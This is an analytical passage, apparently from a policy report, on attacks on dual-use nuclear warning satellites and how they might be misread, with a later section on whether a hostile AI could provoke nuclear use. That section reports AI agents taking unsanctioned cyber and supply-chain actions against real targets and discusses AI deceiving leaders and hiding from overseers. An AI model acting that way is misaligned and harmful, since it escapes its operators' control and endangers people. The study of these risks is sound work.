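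Governments run their own games, with officials who might face the real decision, but usually keep the findings secret. General Whiting said in April 2026 that US Space Command had finished an exercise about weapons of mass destruction in orbit the month before, according to GB News' *Britain and US ramp up drills to counter ‘devastating’ Russian nuclear space*. Harrison and colleagues point out that this secrecy is dangerous because American leaders may learn lessons from such games that their foreign counterparts never hear, and then misjudge how those counterparts will react. They also cite an analyst named MacDonald, who complains that players tend to hurry through the crisis to reach the fighting. Leaders would have to decide what a silent satellite meant during that crisis.

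## Measures to prevent attacks or their misreading

Measures can lower the risk of nuclear use by weakening an enemy's motive to attack dual-use satellites, limiting the damage an attack does, or helping the victim interpret it correctly. Several measures now under discussion help with one of these aims but hinder another.

### Separate satellites for nuclear orders

The United States is already moving its nuclear and conventional communications onto separate satellites, although preventing nuclear war was not the main reason. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre, trace the change to Air Force decisions made between 2017 and 2019. Under those decisions, a "strategic" system able to survive a nuclear war will serve national leaders and nuclear forces, and a "tactical" system with more capacity will serve conventional units.

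Wilson and Rumbaugh conclude that acquisition reforms and bureaucratic dynamics explain the separation of nuclear and tactical systems better than strategy does. The most vocal supporters of separation also wanted more autonomy for the space forces. Separation could allow this, because national leaders would keep control of a system that carried nuclear orders but could leave a purely tactical one to military commanders.

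The strategic system is called Evolved Strategic Satcom. According to Defense Daily's *Space Force Holding Reverse Industry Day For Evolved Strategic SATCOM*, Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract in 2025 to build the first two satellites, and a programme official expects more than six in all. The Space Force has planned to deploy them in fiscal 2030 and reach initial operations in fiscal 2032. Until then, nuclear orders will depend on satellites that also serve conventional forces.

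Once the new satellites are working, an enemy that wants to disrupt American ground troops could attack the tactical system and leave the strategic one alone. A 2021 CSIS report, which Wilson and Rumbaugh quote, makes this argument for separating the systems but also warns that an enemy might attack the tactical satellites more readily if it thought the nuclear risk was lower. That is a serious drawback for the US military, though it matters less for the risk of nuclear war because the attacks would fall on satellites with no nuclear role.

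The greater danger is that an attack on a strategic satellite would then look like preparation for a nuclear strike, because few enemies would have another reason to attack one. Officials would be right to think so only if conventional attackers could tell the two kinds of satellite apart. According to the CSIS report, it is doubtful that they could, or that they would believe an American statement about which was which. Attackers in the 2016 wargame had the same difficulty.

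Such mistakes could lead officials to overestimate the risk of a nuclear strike. In the hypothetical wars used earlier to explain misinterpreted warning, suppose that 2 per cent of conventional attackers hit the strategic satellites on purpose and another 8 per cent hit them by mistake. The chance that an attack on these satellites signalled a nuclear strike would be about 16 per cent, but officials who did not allow for mistakes would put it at 48 per cent. The United States could reduce the error by publicly identifying its strategic satellites, but that would also help an enemy planning a nuclear strike.

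### Why warning is harder to separate

Wilson and Rumbaugh deal only with communication satellites. Separating nuclear from conventional functions is harder for early-warning satellites because the same infrared sensors serve both. The United States would have to build a second set of satellites for regional warning and stop sending data from the first set to regional commanders. Troops would lose a source of warning, and Russia and China could not verify that the data had stopped flowing.

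A satellite reserved for nuclear warning would still alert US homeland defences, so an enemy planning a limited nuclear strike would still have a motive to attack it. An enemy fighting a conventional war would lose most of its motive. Attacks would therefore be rarer but more alarming, because they would be more likely to precede a nuclear strike.

The United States is not planning this kind of separation. Albon reports that the Space Force is preparing to field a new warning network that will rely on many more satellites in low and medium orbits.

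### Large constellations

Spreading nuclear command and control over many satellites would give an enemy less reason to attack, and leaders who had lost a few satellites could wait to find out why. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, argued for this by asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if he spread the system over 400, in remarks quoted by the Atlantic Council. An enemy able to destroy 20 satellites could eliminate all six AEHF satellites and all six SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, but only 5 per cent of a constellation of 400.

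| Design | Conventional motive to attack | Damage from one loss | How an attack would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few shared satellites | Strong | A gap or thinner coverage | Ambiguous |
| A few satellites for nuclear use only | Weak, if the enemy can identify them | A gap or thinner coverage | Probably nuclear preparation |
| A large shared constellation | Weak for any one satellite, strong for the whole network | Almost none | A small attack minor, a large one very alarming |

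Large constellations protect best against weapons that destroy one satellite at a time. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025) cites a Chinese simulation in which 99 satellites carrying lasers, microwave devices and other instruments approached nearly 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours, or about 14 each. The simulation suggests that Chinese researchers do not regard large numbers of satellites as a complete defence, although approaching a satellite in a simulation is much easier than disabling one in orbit. A cyber operation against shared ground systems or software could also affect many satellites at once.

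A report quoted by SpaceNews estimates that a high-altitude nuclear explosion would raise peak radiation in parts of the Earth's radiation belts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, enough to disable most or all unhardened satellites in low orbit within weeks or months. Most low-orbit satellites are designed for a fairly benign radiation environment, according to Defense One (2024). Babin and colleagues report that an American nuclear test in 1962 destroyed nine of the 25 satellites then in orbit.

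If the satellites failed slowly, leaders would have time to think, but they would also know that they were going to lose their warning, which is the condition that creates Acton's damage-limitation window. Hardening the satellites would help. In 2024 the Space Force was studying nuclear protection for its missile-tracking satellites, and the results could change the design of later batches (Albon 2024, *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*).

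Large constellations can also increase entanglement. If hundreds of satellites both guide conventional interceptors and warn of nuclear attack, an enemy trying to disable the conventional network would have to attack many of them, which would gradually degrade nuclear warning too. The defender's leaders could ignore the first few losses, but at some point they no longer could, and neither side would know that threshold in advance.

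The Atlantic Council also warns that the Pentagon's move to large constellations may not give enough priority to nuclear command, because several of the agencies now responsible for buying the satellites do not concentrate on "nuclear surety", the set of programmes that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control with no margin for error. A network that works nearly all the time is acceptable for conventional users but not for a president trying to send or withhold a nuclear order.

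### Commercial satellites

The Pentagon is moving towards a "hybrid" space architecture that combines government, allied and commercial satellites. The Atlantic Council sees clear benefits for most missions but doubts that the approach suits NC3. *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk* (Shabbir, April 2026) contrasts this approach with the classified, government-owned systems of the 1960s, which their designers had insulated from outside influence.

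Sending nuclear orders over a commercial network as well as the AEHF satellites would make the orders harder to block, so an attack on AEHF would achieve less. But an enemy may already have strong reasons to attack the commercial network in a conventional war. Ukrainian forces, for example, have used Starlink to coordinate drone strikes. If Starlink carried American nuclear orders, a Russian attack on it to stop those strikes would also be an attack on American nuclear command.

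Private ownership of satellites could also weaken positive control, which requires that a president's order always gets through. Babin and colleagues recount how Elon Musk activated Starlink over Ukraine within hours of a minister's public appeal in February 2022. An owner who can start a service that quickly may also be able to restrict it. Contracts and emergency laws could reduce this risk. Using commercial satellites only as an extra backup could also help, although an enemy might not know, or believe, that their role was so limited.

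### Keep-out zones

James Acton and Thomas MacDonald of the Carnegie Endowment have proposed a rule for behaviour in orbit that would apply whatever a satellite's mission. They argue for it briefly in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One), written after Russia's anti-satellite test of November 2021. They and Vaddi set it out in full in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

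China, Russia and the United States would each promise not to manoeuvre a satellite within 700 kilometres of another's declared satellites in geostationary orbit or in Molniya orbits, which are highly elliptical. Each year, the three governments would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they wanted to protect. Because a list could include any state-owned satellite in these orbits, no government would have to reveal which ones served its nuclear forces.

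Governments sometimes need to move satellites past one another, so the proposal allows exceptions. A state would have to give 24 hours' notice before its satellite reached the edge of a zone, keep it at least 250 kilometres from the protected satellite, limit its time in the zone as much as possible, and send in only one satellite at a time.

A satellite at the edge of a zone would need about a day to reach the centre by a fuel-efficient route. It could do so in six hours by burning as much fuel as a communication satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. By a rough straight-line estimate, a satellite that burned a large share of its lifetime fuel could arrive in under half an hour, though an attacker would probably want to save fuel in case the target moved. The exception also shortens the warning, because a satellite starting 250 kilometres away at the speed of the six-hour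 crossing would arrive in about two hours.

Larger zones would give more warning but force governments to move more satellites. The Carnegie Endowment counted how many geostationary satellites would have had to move in January 2021. The distances are approximate.

| Minimum separation | US–Russia | Russia–China | China–US | Total to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees (370 km) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
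| 1 degree (740 km) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.5 degrees (1,100 km) | 7 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 degrees (1,470 km) | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The zones would mainly help a government judge why another country's satellite was approaching. With a rule in place, a government that meant no harm would have good reason to stay outside the zone, even during a war, so an unannounced entry would be better evidence of hostile intent. The targeted country would also have time to move its satellite. Acton and MacDonald accept that the zones could not stop a determined attacker.

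To enforce the rule, each government would ideally check the space around its satellites every two or three hours. No single sensor can do this everywhere. Ordinary telescopes fail in daylight and under cloud, although commercial infrared telescopes have tracked geostationary satellites by day. Radio telescopes can locate a satellite only while it is transmitting, and radars that reach this altitude are expensive and cover only a small part of the sky. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi think the United States could probably already verify the agreement for most of geostationary orbit. They are less sure about Russia and least sure about China. A state with poor tracking might miss a real violation or, in a crisis, suspect one that had not happened.

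The zones face a political problem because the satellites also have conventional roles. China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten these satellites because US forces depend on them, and under the zones both countries would give up a position from which they could strike quickly. Acton and his co-authors expect the bargain to become fairer as China and Russia put more of their own military satellites in high orbits, including the warning satellites that a state planning to launch on warning cannot easily do without.

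The rule would also leave large gaps. It would not restrict jamming, cyber operations or missiles fired from Earth. It would not protect privately owned satellites, so nuclear communications would lose the zones' protection if they moved onto commercial networks. It also would not protect the low- and medium-orbit satellites that the United States is adding to its warning network.

A ban on high-altitude anti-satellite tests could reduce some of the remaining risk, as could defending satellites directly. Townsend explores such a ban in *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban*, though he thinks it is no longer reasonable for the United States to accept one alone. Anti-satellite missiles are still unproven in geosynchronous orbit, so a ban could leave commanders unsure whether the missiles would work there. General Whiting listed "active protection of satellites" among Space Command's funding priorities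 in March 2026, according to the War Department's *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026). Guard satellites could stay near American ones without breaking the keep-out rule, but if they chased an intruder towards a Russian satellite, Moscow might think it was under attack.

### The 1971 duty to report interference

The United States and the Soviet Union's Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War took effect on 30 September 1971. Under Article 3, each government must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

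The text does not mention satellites, but its wording covers those that form part of a warning system. A government that notices interference with them must notify the other government, which can then explain or deny it. The text does not forbid the interference itself. Such a notice would have been useful in May 1967, when American officers thought the Soviet Union was jamming their radars.

The rule would work less well in a war. A government that had just lost its warning satellites would have to notify the suspected attacker, which would confirm that the attack had succeeded, so it might prefer to say nothing. If the United States did send a notice, Russia could reply that it had only wanted to get conventional missiles past American defences, but US officials would have little reason to believe this. China is not a party to the agreement.

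The agreement also requires each party to give advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond its own territory and towards the other party, according to PNND, a network of parliamentarians. Such notices matter more when satellites are out of action, because officials then have less data to identify a radar track. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile in January 1995. A warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes, and he ordered the missile forces to prepare to launch. The military later recognised the mistake.

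The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2021 that China and the United States had no agreement to exchange launch notices. It proposed that China, Russia and the United States announce all space launches, and tests of missiles and interceptors above set limits, at least 24 hours ahead. This would cost little and would not require any country to give up weapons, but it would not help a country determine why a satellite had stopped working.

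### New START's rule and its expiry

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, prohibited some interference with satellites. Each country agreed not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which include the satellites and other sensors a country uses to check compliance. American and Soviet negotiators first wrote such a rule into the arms control agreements of the early 1970s.

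As the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it, the rule protected monitoring of the treaty and did not single out warning satellites. A satellite that photographed missile silos clearly qualified. An infrared satellite could have qualified if the United States used it to observe Russian missile tests, but Russia could have argued that the satellite's work for regional missile defences had nothing to do with the treaty. The rule did not cover commercial satellites, and it never bound China.

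New START's non-interference rule ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Sean Wilson notes in *A New Era*, an analysis for CSIS. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, without verification. This would not have preserved the rule on satellites. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States has since proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

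The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that, now that the treaty has expired, intelligence analysts who see interference with a warning satellite could suspect an attack is under way. They could have suspected this before the treaty expired, and a country ready to fight the United States might have ignored its ban on interference. Losing the ban probably matters most in peacetime and early in a crisis, when a government that still wanted to keep its agreements would have had a legal reason to leave the satellites alone.

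### Whether the law forbids an attack in war

Neither agreement now forbids Russia or the United States from attacking the other's warning satellites in a war. The 1971 agreement requires only notification, and New START's prohibition has lapsed. Even a new prohibition might not hold in wartime. *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla and written before New START was extended in 2021, proposed a global ban on interference with government and commercial satellites in peacetime. It conceded that such a ban would almost certainly be unenforceable in war, because satellites would be too useful to the enemy to leave alone.

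According to the article, a peacetime ban would discourage attacks early in a crisis, partly because violating it would send a strong signal that the attacker meant to escalate. But if the attacker goes ahead anyway for conventional reasons, the same signal makes a misreading more likely. The cheap satellite sensors the article proposes for detecting interference would help, because officials could at least rule out some accidents.

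More general international law gives satellites limited protection. Babin and colleagues point out that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, would apply to any use of force against a satellite. But it permits attacks on military objectives, and a satellite that helps to shoot down an enemy's missiles would probably qualify as one. The United Nations Charter restricts when states may use force at all, although legal scholars have only begun to examine when a threat to satellites would justify force in self-defence. Babin and colleagues urge states to respond cautiously to a weapon in space, since overreacting could cause the catastrophe that states want to avoid.

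## Whether a hostile AI could provoke nuclear use by degrading warning

Treaties and keep-out zones restrain governments, but a government may not be behind every attack on a warning system. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two countries into fighting each other. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main worry during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, though none ever did.

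The institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, considers catalytic war more plausible now because the third party would not need its own nuclear weapons. In theory, that party could use AI-assisted cyber operations against early-warning satellites and radars. Less sophisticated groups probably could not carry out such attacks today, but the institute expects AI to make them easier. It also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party strikes both countries and each blames the other.

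A small version of the problem occurred in 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded without first checking the report, though only with a tweet saying that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

The third party could also be a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own aims against the will of its operators and of governments. If it disabled warning satellites during a crisis, people would still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the more familiar fear is that governments will hand that decision to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do that, and that AI instead raises the risk of nuclear war through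 human failings such as miscalculation. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke similarly distinguish the use of AI inside nuclear command systems from its use against them.

### What RAND concluded about AI and nuclear war

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

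Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* summarises findings that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. Humans are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

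This finding does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war. RAND was asking about human extinction, so a war that killed billions but left survivors would not meet its test. Vermeer writes that a nuclear war started by an AI would be cataclysmic.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways RAND described in which AI might lead to nuclear use: a government could put AI into the decision chain, an AI could deceive decision-makers, or an AI could take control without authority. Deception might be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data. Degrading warning does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because leaders would draw their own conclusions from the loss of true missile reports, not from false reports supplied by the AI.

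RAND also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people or hide from them, and could keep running after they were gone. Provoking a nuclear war is less demanding. The AI would still need access and concealment, but it would not need to survive the war.

To provoke nuclear use by degrading warning, an AI would first have to gain access to protected systems and disable enough independent sensors to alarm the victim. The loss would also have to come during a crisis, and the victim would have to blame a nuclear-armed rival. The victim's leaders would then have to decide to use nuclear weapons rather than wait.

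### Access to protected systems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the most detailed tests of what AI systems can do in cyber operations. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which means roughly a sixfold increase each year instead of a threefold one.

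Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over in a long series of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

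Success on these ranges does not show that any AI could get into a nuclear warning system. The networks are small, and the model begins with access to them, so the tests leave out gaining access, the step that would matter most here. AISI also notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model can try again after failing on a range, but a failed attempt on a military network might lead its defenders to close the weakness. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

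An attacker also could not rehearse on the real target. In a summary of a podcast on AI and nuclear deterrence, Rodriguez reports the guests' view that this makes it nearly impossible to be confident that a malware campaign would work. A government planning a disarming strike would need near-certainty, because failure would bring retaliation, so this uncertainty is a strong deterrent. It would be a weaker deterrent for a hostile AI with little to lose from a failed attempt.

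In 2026, some AI agents attacked targets without authorisation. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." Its follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through the software or suppliers they depend on. AISI also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

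These cases are evidence that developers and testers do not fully control what capable agents do, but not that an agent could enter a guarded military network. An agent can also overstep its instructions during a test without having any lasting aim of its own.

Control may become harder as cyber abilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

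### Loss across enough sensors

An AI that got into one system would still have to create an alarming gap in the victim's warning. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the 2023 wargame on cyber attacks, uses network theory to examine this problem in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). A network consists of nodes joined by links, and a hub is a node with many links. A network that relies on a few hubs can fail after losing very little, while a dense network of small nodes, such as the internet, keeps working after losing many of them at random.

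Modern nuclear intelligence draws on satellites, aircraft and ground stations, so Schneider expects the loss of any one sensor to matter little. An attacker would need different methods to access and disable each kind of sensor, and the difficulty would rise steeply with each kind added to the attack. Software that combines data from the remaining sensors can also help operators maintain a usable picture of events.

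Processing hubs are more important because data from many sensors pass through a few centres. Those centres often serve conventional forces too, which makes them attractive targets even in a limited war. Schneider expects inadvertent nuclear use to be most likely in networks where a few large hubs serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Separate, dense networks would resist attack best but would also be the most expensive and least efficient. She derives these expectations from theory, and there has been no real attack on nuclear warning systems to test them against.

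Schneider's description fits intelligence gathering in general better than it fits launch detection. China and Russia each have only a few early-warning satellites, and by her own reasoning, losing a single sensor in such a sparse network could matter a great deal. Her conclusion applies best to the United States, because it has more satellites and is adding many more. But the American design described in the 2011 instruction sent the satellites' data through one control station in Colorado, which is the kind of hub she worries about.

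Sensors can also be less independent than they look if their data pass through the same centre. Suppose an AI had a 10 per cent chance of cutting off the satellite data and an independent 10 per cent chance of cutting off the radar data. Its chance of cutting off both would be 1 per cent. If both kinds of data passed through a single centre that it had a 10 per cent chance of disabling, its chance of cutting off both would be 10 per cent. Backup centres reduce this risk, and Strategic Command had planned for the loss of both its main processing stations.

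### A crisis and a rival to blame

Without a crisis, leaders would probably treat a loss of warning as a fault, much as Russia did when its last old satellites failed in 2015. An AI that had secretly gained access could wait for a crisis, but a software update could end its access first. Schneider cites research by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan on how difficult it is to create a cyber exploit and keep it working.

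The Modern War Institute argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about each other and may not take the time to trace an attack properly. Governments took 75 days to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack, which suggests how long they might have to act without proof they could share. But uncertainty does not always lead to blame. In the 2016 exercise, interference affected the satellites of two rival countries at once, much as it would in a double-sided attack, and one country responded by moving its spacecraft away.

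If a hostile AI blinded American warning satellites during a conventional war between Russia and the United States, American officials would readily believe that Russia was responsible, because the satellites also support conventional operations and Russia would have a reason to attack them. For the same reason, the attack would be weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. Before any fighting, losing the satellites would be more alarming, but officials would have less reason to be sure that Russia was responsible.

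Leaders who lose warning satellites should be less afraid of a nuclear strike if a third party might have caused the loss. In the hypothetical wars described earlier, if conventional attackers rarely blinded the satellites, the chance that a loss preceded a planned nuclear strike was 48 per cent (180 wars out of 376). If third parties caused another 400 losses in wars where no one was planning a nuclear strike, that chance would fall to 23 per cent. This would reassure leaders only if they considered that a third party might be responsible, which reports of AI agents attacking targets on their own make more likely.

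The 1971 agreement between Moscow and Washington could also be more useful if a third party attacked than if either government did. If an AI interfered with both countries' warning systems, the agreement would require each to notify the other. An American official who learned that Russia had lost satellites at the same time as the United States would have a reason to doubt that Russia was the attacker, although a suspicious official might think the Russian notice was a lie.

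### Nuclear use or waiting

Leaders would then have to decide that using nuclear weapons was better than finding out more. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes this decision as the end of a complex process that draws on many interdependent systems. Under launch on warning, the process may take minutes, but in other situations leaders may have days or weeks.

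Losing satellites does not by itself put leaders under the shorter deadline, so they could alert their forces, call the other government and wait. The alerts of 1961 and 1967 went no further than preparing bombers, and in the 2023 wargame no team that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. Schneider concludes that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they know their systems are vulnerable to cyber attack.

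This evidence comes from a few incidents and from players who risked nothing, so it cannot show that the chance is negligible. A government with a small arsenal, few sensors and a plan to launch on warning would have more reason to fear waiting than the United States would.

### How the conditions combine

The chance that an attempt leads to nuclear use is the product of the chances of each condition, given that the earlier ones have been met. The table shows this calculation for one attempt by an AI trying to start a war. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

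| Condition | Each judged separately | Allowing for correlations | Same, but with better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to protected systems | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Loss across enough sensors | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| A crisis at the time | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Blame on a nuclear rival | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Nuclear use chosen over waiting | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| All five | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 62,500 |

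In the first set of numbers, the conditions are unrelated. In the second, an AI that reaches a hub can disable several sensors together, and it waits for a crisis to do so. The crisis makes leaders quicker to blame their rival and somewhat readier to use nuclear weapons. These connections raise the total by a factor of 80, although the AI is no better at gaining access.

Better protection can cancel the increase that comes from the conditions being related. If it cuts the chance of access from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that all the conditions are met falls below the figure for unrelated conditions. That chance can never exceed the chance of the least likely condition. If there is a 5 per cent chance that leaders choose nuclear use, an AI that was certain to meet every other condition would still fail 19 times out of 20.

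Progress in AI would mostly affect the probability of access and the number of sensors lost. If the probability of access rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the total probability would rise a hundredfold, whereas the probability of blame is already so high in this example that it could not rise much. The AISI results do not show access to warning systems, but they matter because they concern access, the condition that could change fastest.

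Some correlations make the attacker less likely to succeed. If satellites and radars all failed in the same minute, officials might suspect a software fault or an intruder in a shared hub before they suspected a missile strike. Players in the 2023 game also became more cautious when they doubted their own command systems, so an AI that caused wider damage might make leaders less willing to fire. If either effect halved one of the chances in the table, it would halve the total.

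### Missing information and false information

An AI could instead try to create false signs of an attack. The fictional scenarios in the Modern War Institute's article all involve this kind of deception, including false satellite images of moving missile launchers and a faked video of commanders planning a first strike. Schneider adds a third possibility, in which an attacker alters just enough data to make operators doubt everything they see.

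| | Degrading warning | Falsifying warning | Undermining trust in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials see | A gap in coverage | Signs of an attack | Reports that may or may not be true |
| What the attacker must achieve | Cut off enough sensors or a hub | Make the false signs agree with other evidence | Make errors that operators notice but cannot isolate |
| Pressure of time | Low until another alarm occurs | Possibly minutes | Low until another alarm occurs |
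| What protects the victim | Backups, and the option to wait | Comparison between sensors | Manual checks and separate channels |

An attacker who degrades warning does not have to fake a convincing missile attack. False missiles would have to appear to both satellites and radars at the right times and on matching paths, which dual phenomenology is meant to check. Schneider expects that it would be hard to change the overall picture with false data from one sensor or a handful, because processing systems can compare many sources and discard data that do not fit.

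A gap in coverage gives leaders much less reason to fire than a convincing false warning of an attack would, because it shows no missiles, targets or time of impact. Under American procedures, an outage does not count as a missile event, and it cannot meet Russia's condition for nuclear use of "reliable data" about a missile launch.

Degrading warning is dangerous mainly because it makes a later mistake harder to correct. Suppose that a country's radars produced a false track that looked like an attack once every 100 days on average, and that its satellites exposed 99 per cent of those errors. The chance of an uncorrected false alarm over ten days would be about 0.1 per cent with working satellites and about 10 per cent without them. These numbers are illustrative, and alarms that serious appear to be much rarer. Still, an attacker that only removed information could benefit from a false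 alarm it did not cause. Without the satellites, officials would also have fewer minutes to judge the alarm.

Schneider considers attacks on operators' trust in a hub the most dangerous kind, and more likely to succeed than attacks that shut a hub down. The software that combines the data is so complex that operators may not understand how it reaches its results, and a few errors they could not explain might lead them to distrust all of its output. A hub that still worked could then become nearly useless. She fears that such confusion, in a force already on alert, could lead to accidental nuclear use, meaning use that no government has chosen.

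The same distrust could also prevent a war, because officers who no longer trusted their screens might dismiss a false report of missiles as well as a true one. The Modern War Institute is more worried about the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely on a system too much and overlook both its false alarms and the attacks it misses. It is hard to predict which reaction would dominate. Schneider concludes that cyber operations will probably not have the "Armageddon effects" on nuclear stability that many people fear.

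### The slower route through alerts and predelegation

An AI might also raise the risk without persuading any leader to use nuclear weapons. A government that discovered an intruder in its warning or command systems might place its forces on alert and give lower commanders authority to retaliate. Several teams in the 2023 game predelegated authority or automated their response because of a vulnerability the enemy had not yet exploited. Schneider warns that once forces are in this condition, a cyber operation that only slightly degraded a weapon or command post could lead to accidental use.

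This route would require much less of the attacker, who would not have to blind the country. Being discovered would not be a failure either, since discovery could itself cause the alert. The alert could also last far longer than a loss of satellites. If the risk of accidental use by forces on alert were 1 in 10,000 each day, it would add up to about 0.3 per cent over a month and 3.6 per cent over a year. These numbers are again illustrative, and no one has measured the real daily risk.

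An alert could also start a crisis where there had been none, because a rival that did not know about the intruder might respond by putting its own forces on alert.

Defenders would also have time to respond. Over weeks, investigators could trace the intruder, repair the system and tell the rival government what had happened. Before any launch, leaders could also cancel an alert or withdraw predelegated authority. The United States put nuclear forces on alert several times during the Cold War without any accidental nuclear explosion, although luck may have contributed to that record. The slower route seems easier to start than provoking a deliberate nuclear response, but it gives people many more chances to intervene.

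### Whether an AI would have a motive

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses AI as a threat under the headings of capability, intent and control. Even an AI able to provoke a nuclear war would have strong reasons to avoid one if it had any long-term aims. It would need electricity, computers, replacement parts and people to maintain them. A large nuclear war could destroy much of this, and the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions could damage electronics far from any target.

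The Sociable quotes RAND's judgement that if an engineered pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down." An AI that started a nuclear war might lose that infrastructure too. An AI that wanted to wipe out humanity could not rely on a nuclear war to do it either, since RAND expects that some people would survive, and they would have good reason to look for the cause.

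The argument that an AI would avoid nuclear war to preserve itself is weaker for some kinds of AI. A system that placed no value on its own survival would not be deterred by the loss of its computers. One that misjudged the danger might expect a limited nuclear exchange far from its data centres, or hope to cripple one country while another country kept it running. If robots could someday maintain power stations and make chips, an AI would depend less on people. RAND treats the ability to operate without human maintainers as a requirement for an AI to cause human extinction, and current systems lack this ability.

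An AI could also damage nuclear warning systems without aiming to start a war. The agents that AISI caught turned to real targets during a cyber evaluation. An agent with a similarly narrow task might break into a shared military hub to get useful data, then disable part of the hub by mistake. Officials who lost their warning would be as uncertain as if the damage had been deliberate, and an explanation from the agent's operators might come too late or fail to convince them.

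An AI that intruded by accident would not wait for a crisis. If the chance of a crisis in the earlier example returned to 10 per cent and the other correlated figures stayed the same, the total probability would be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 625. Each accidental intrusion would be less dangerous than a deliberate one, but there could be far more of them because they would not require an AI that wanted a nuclear war.
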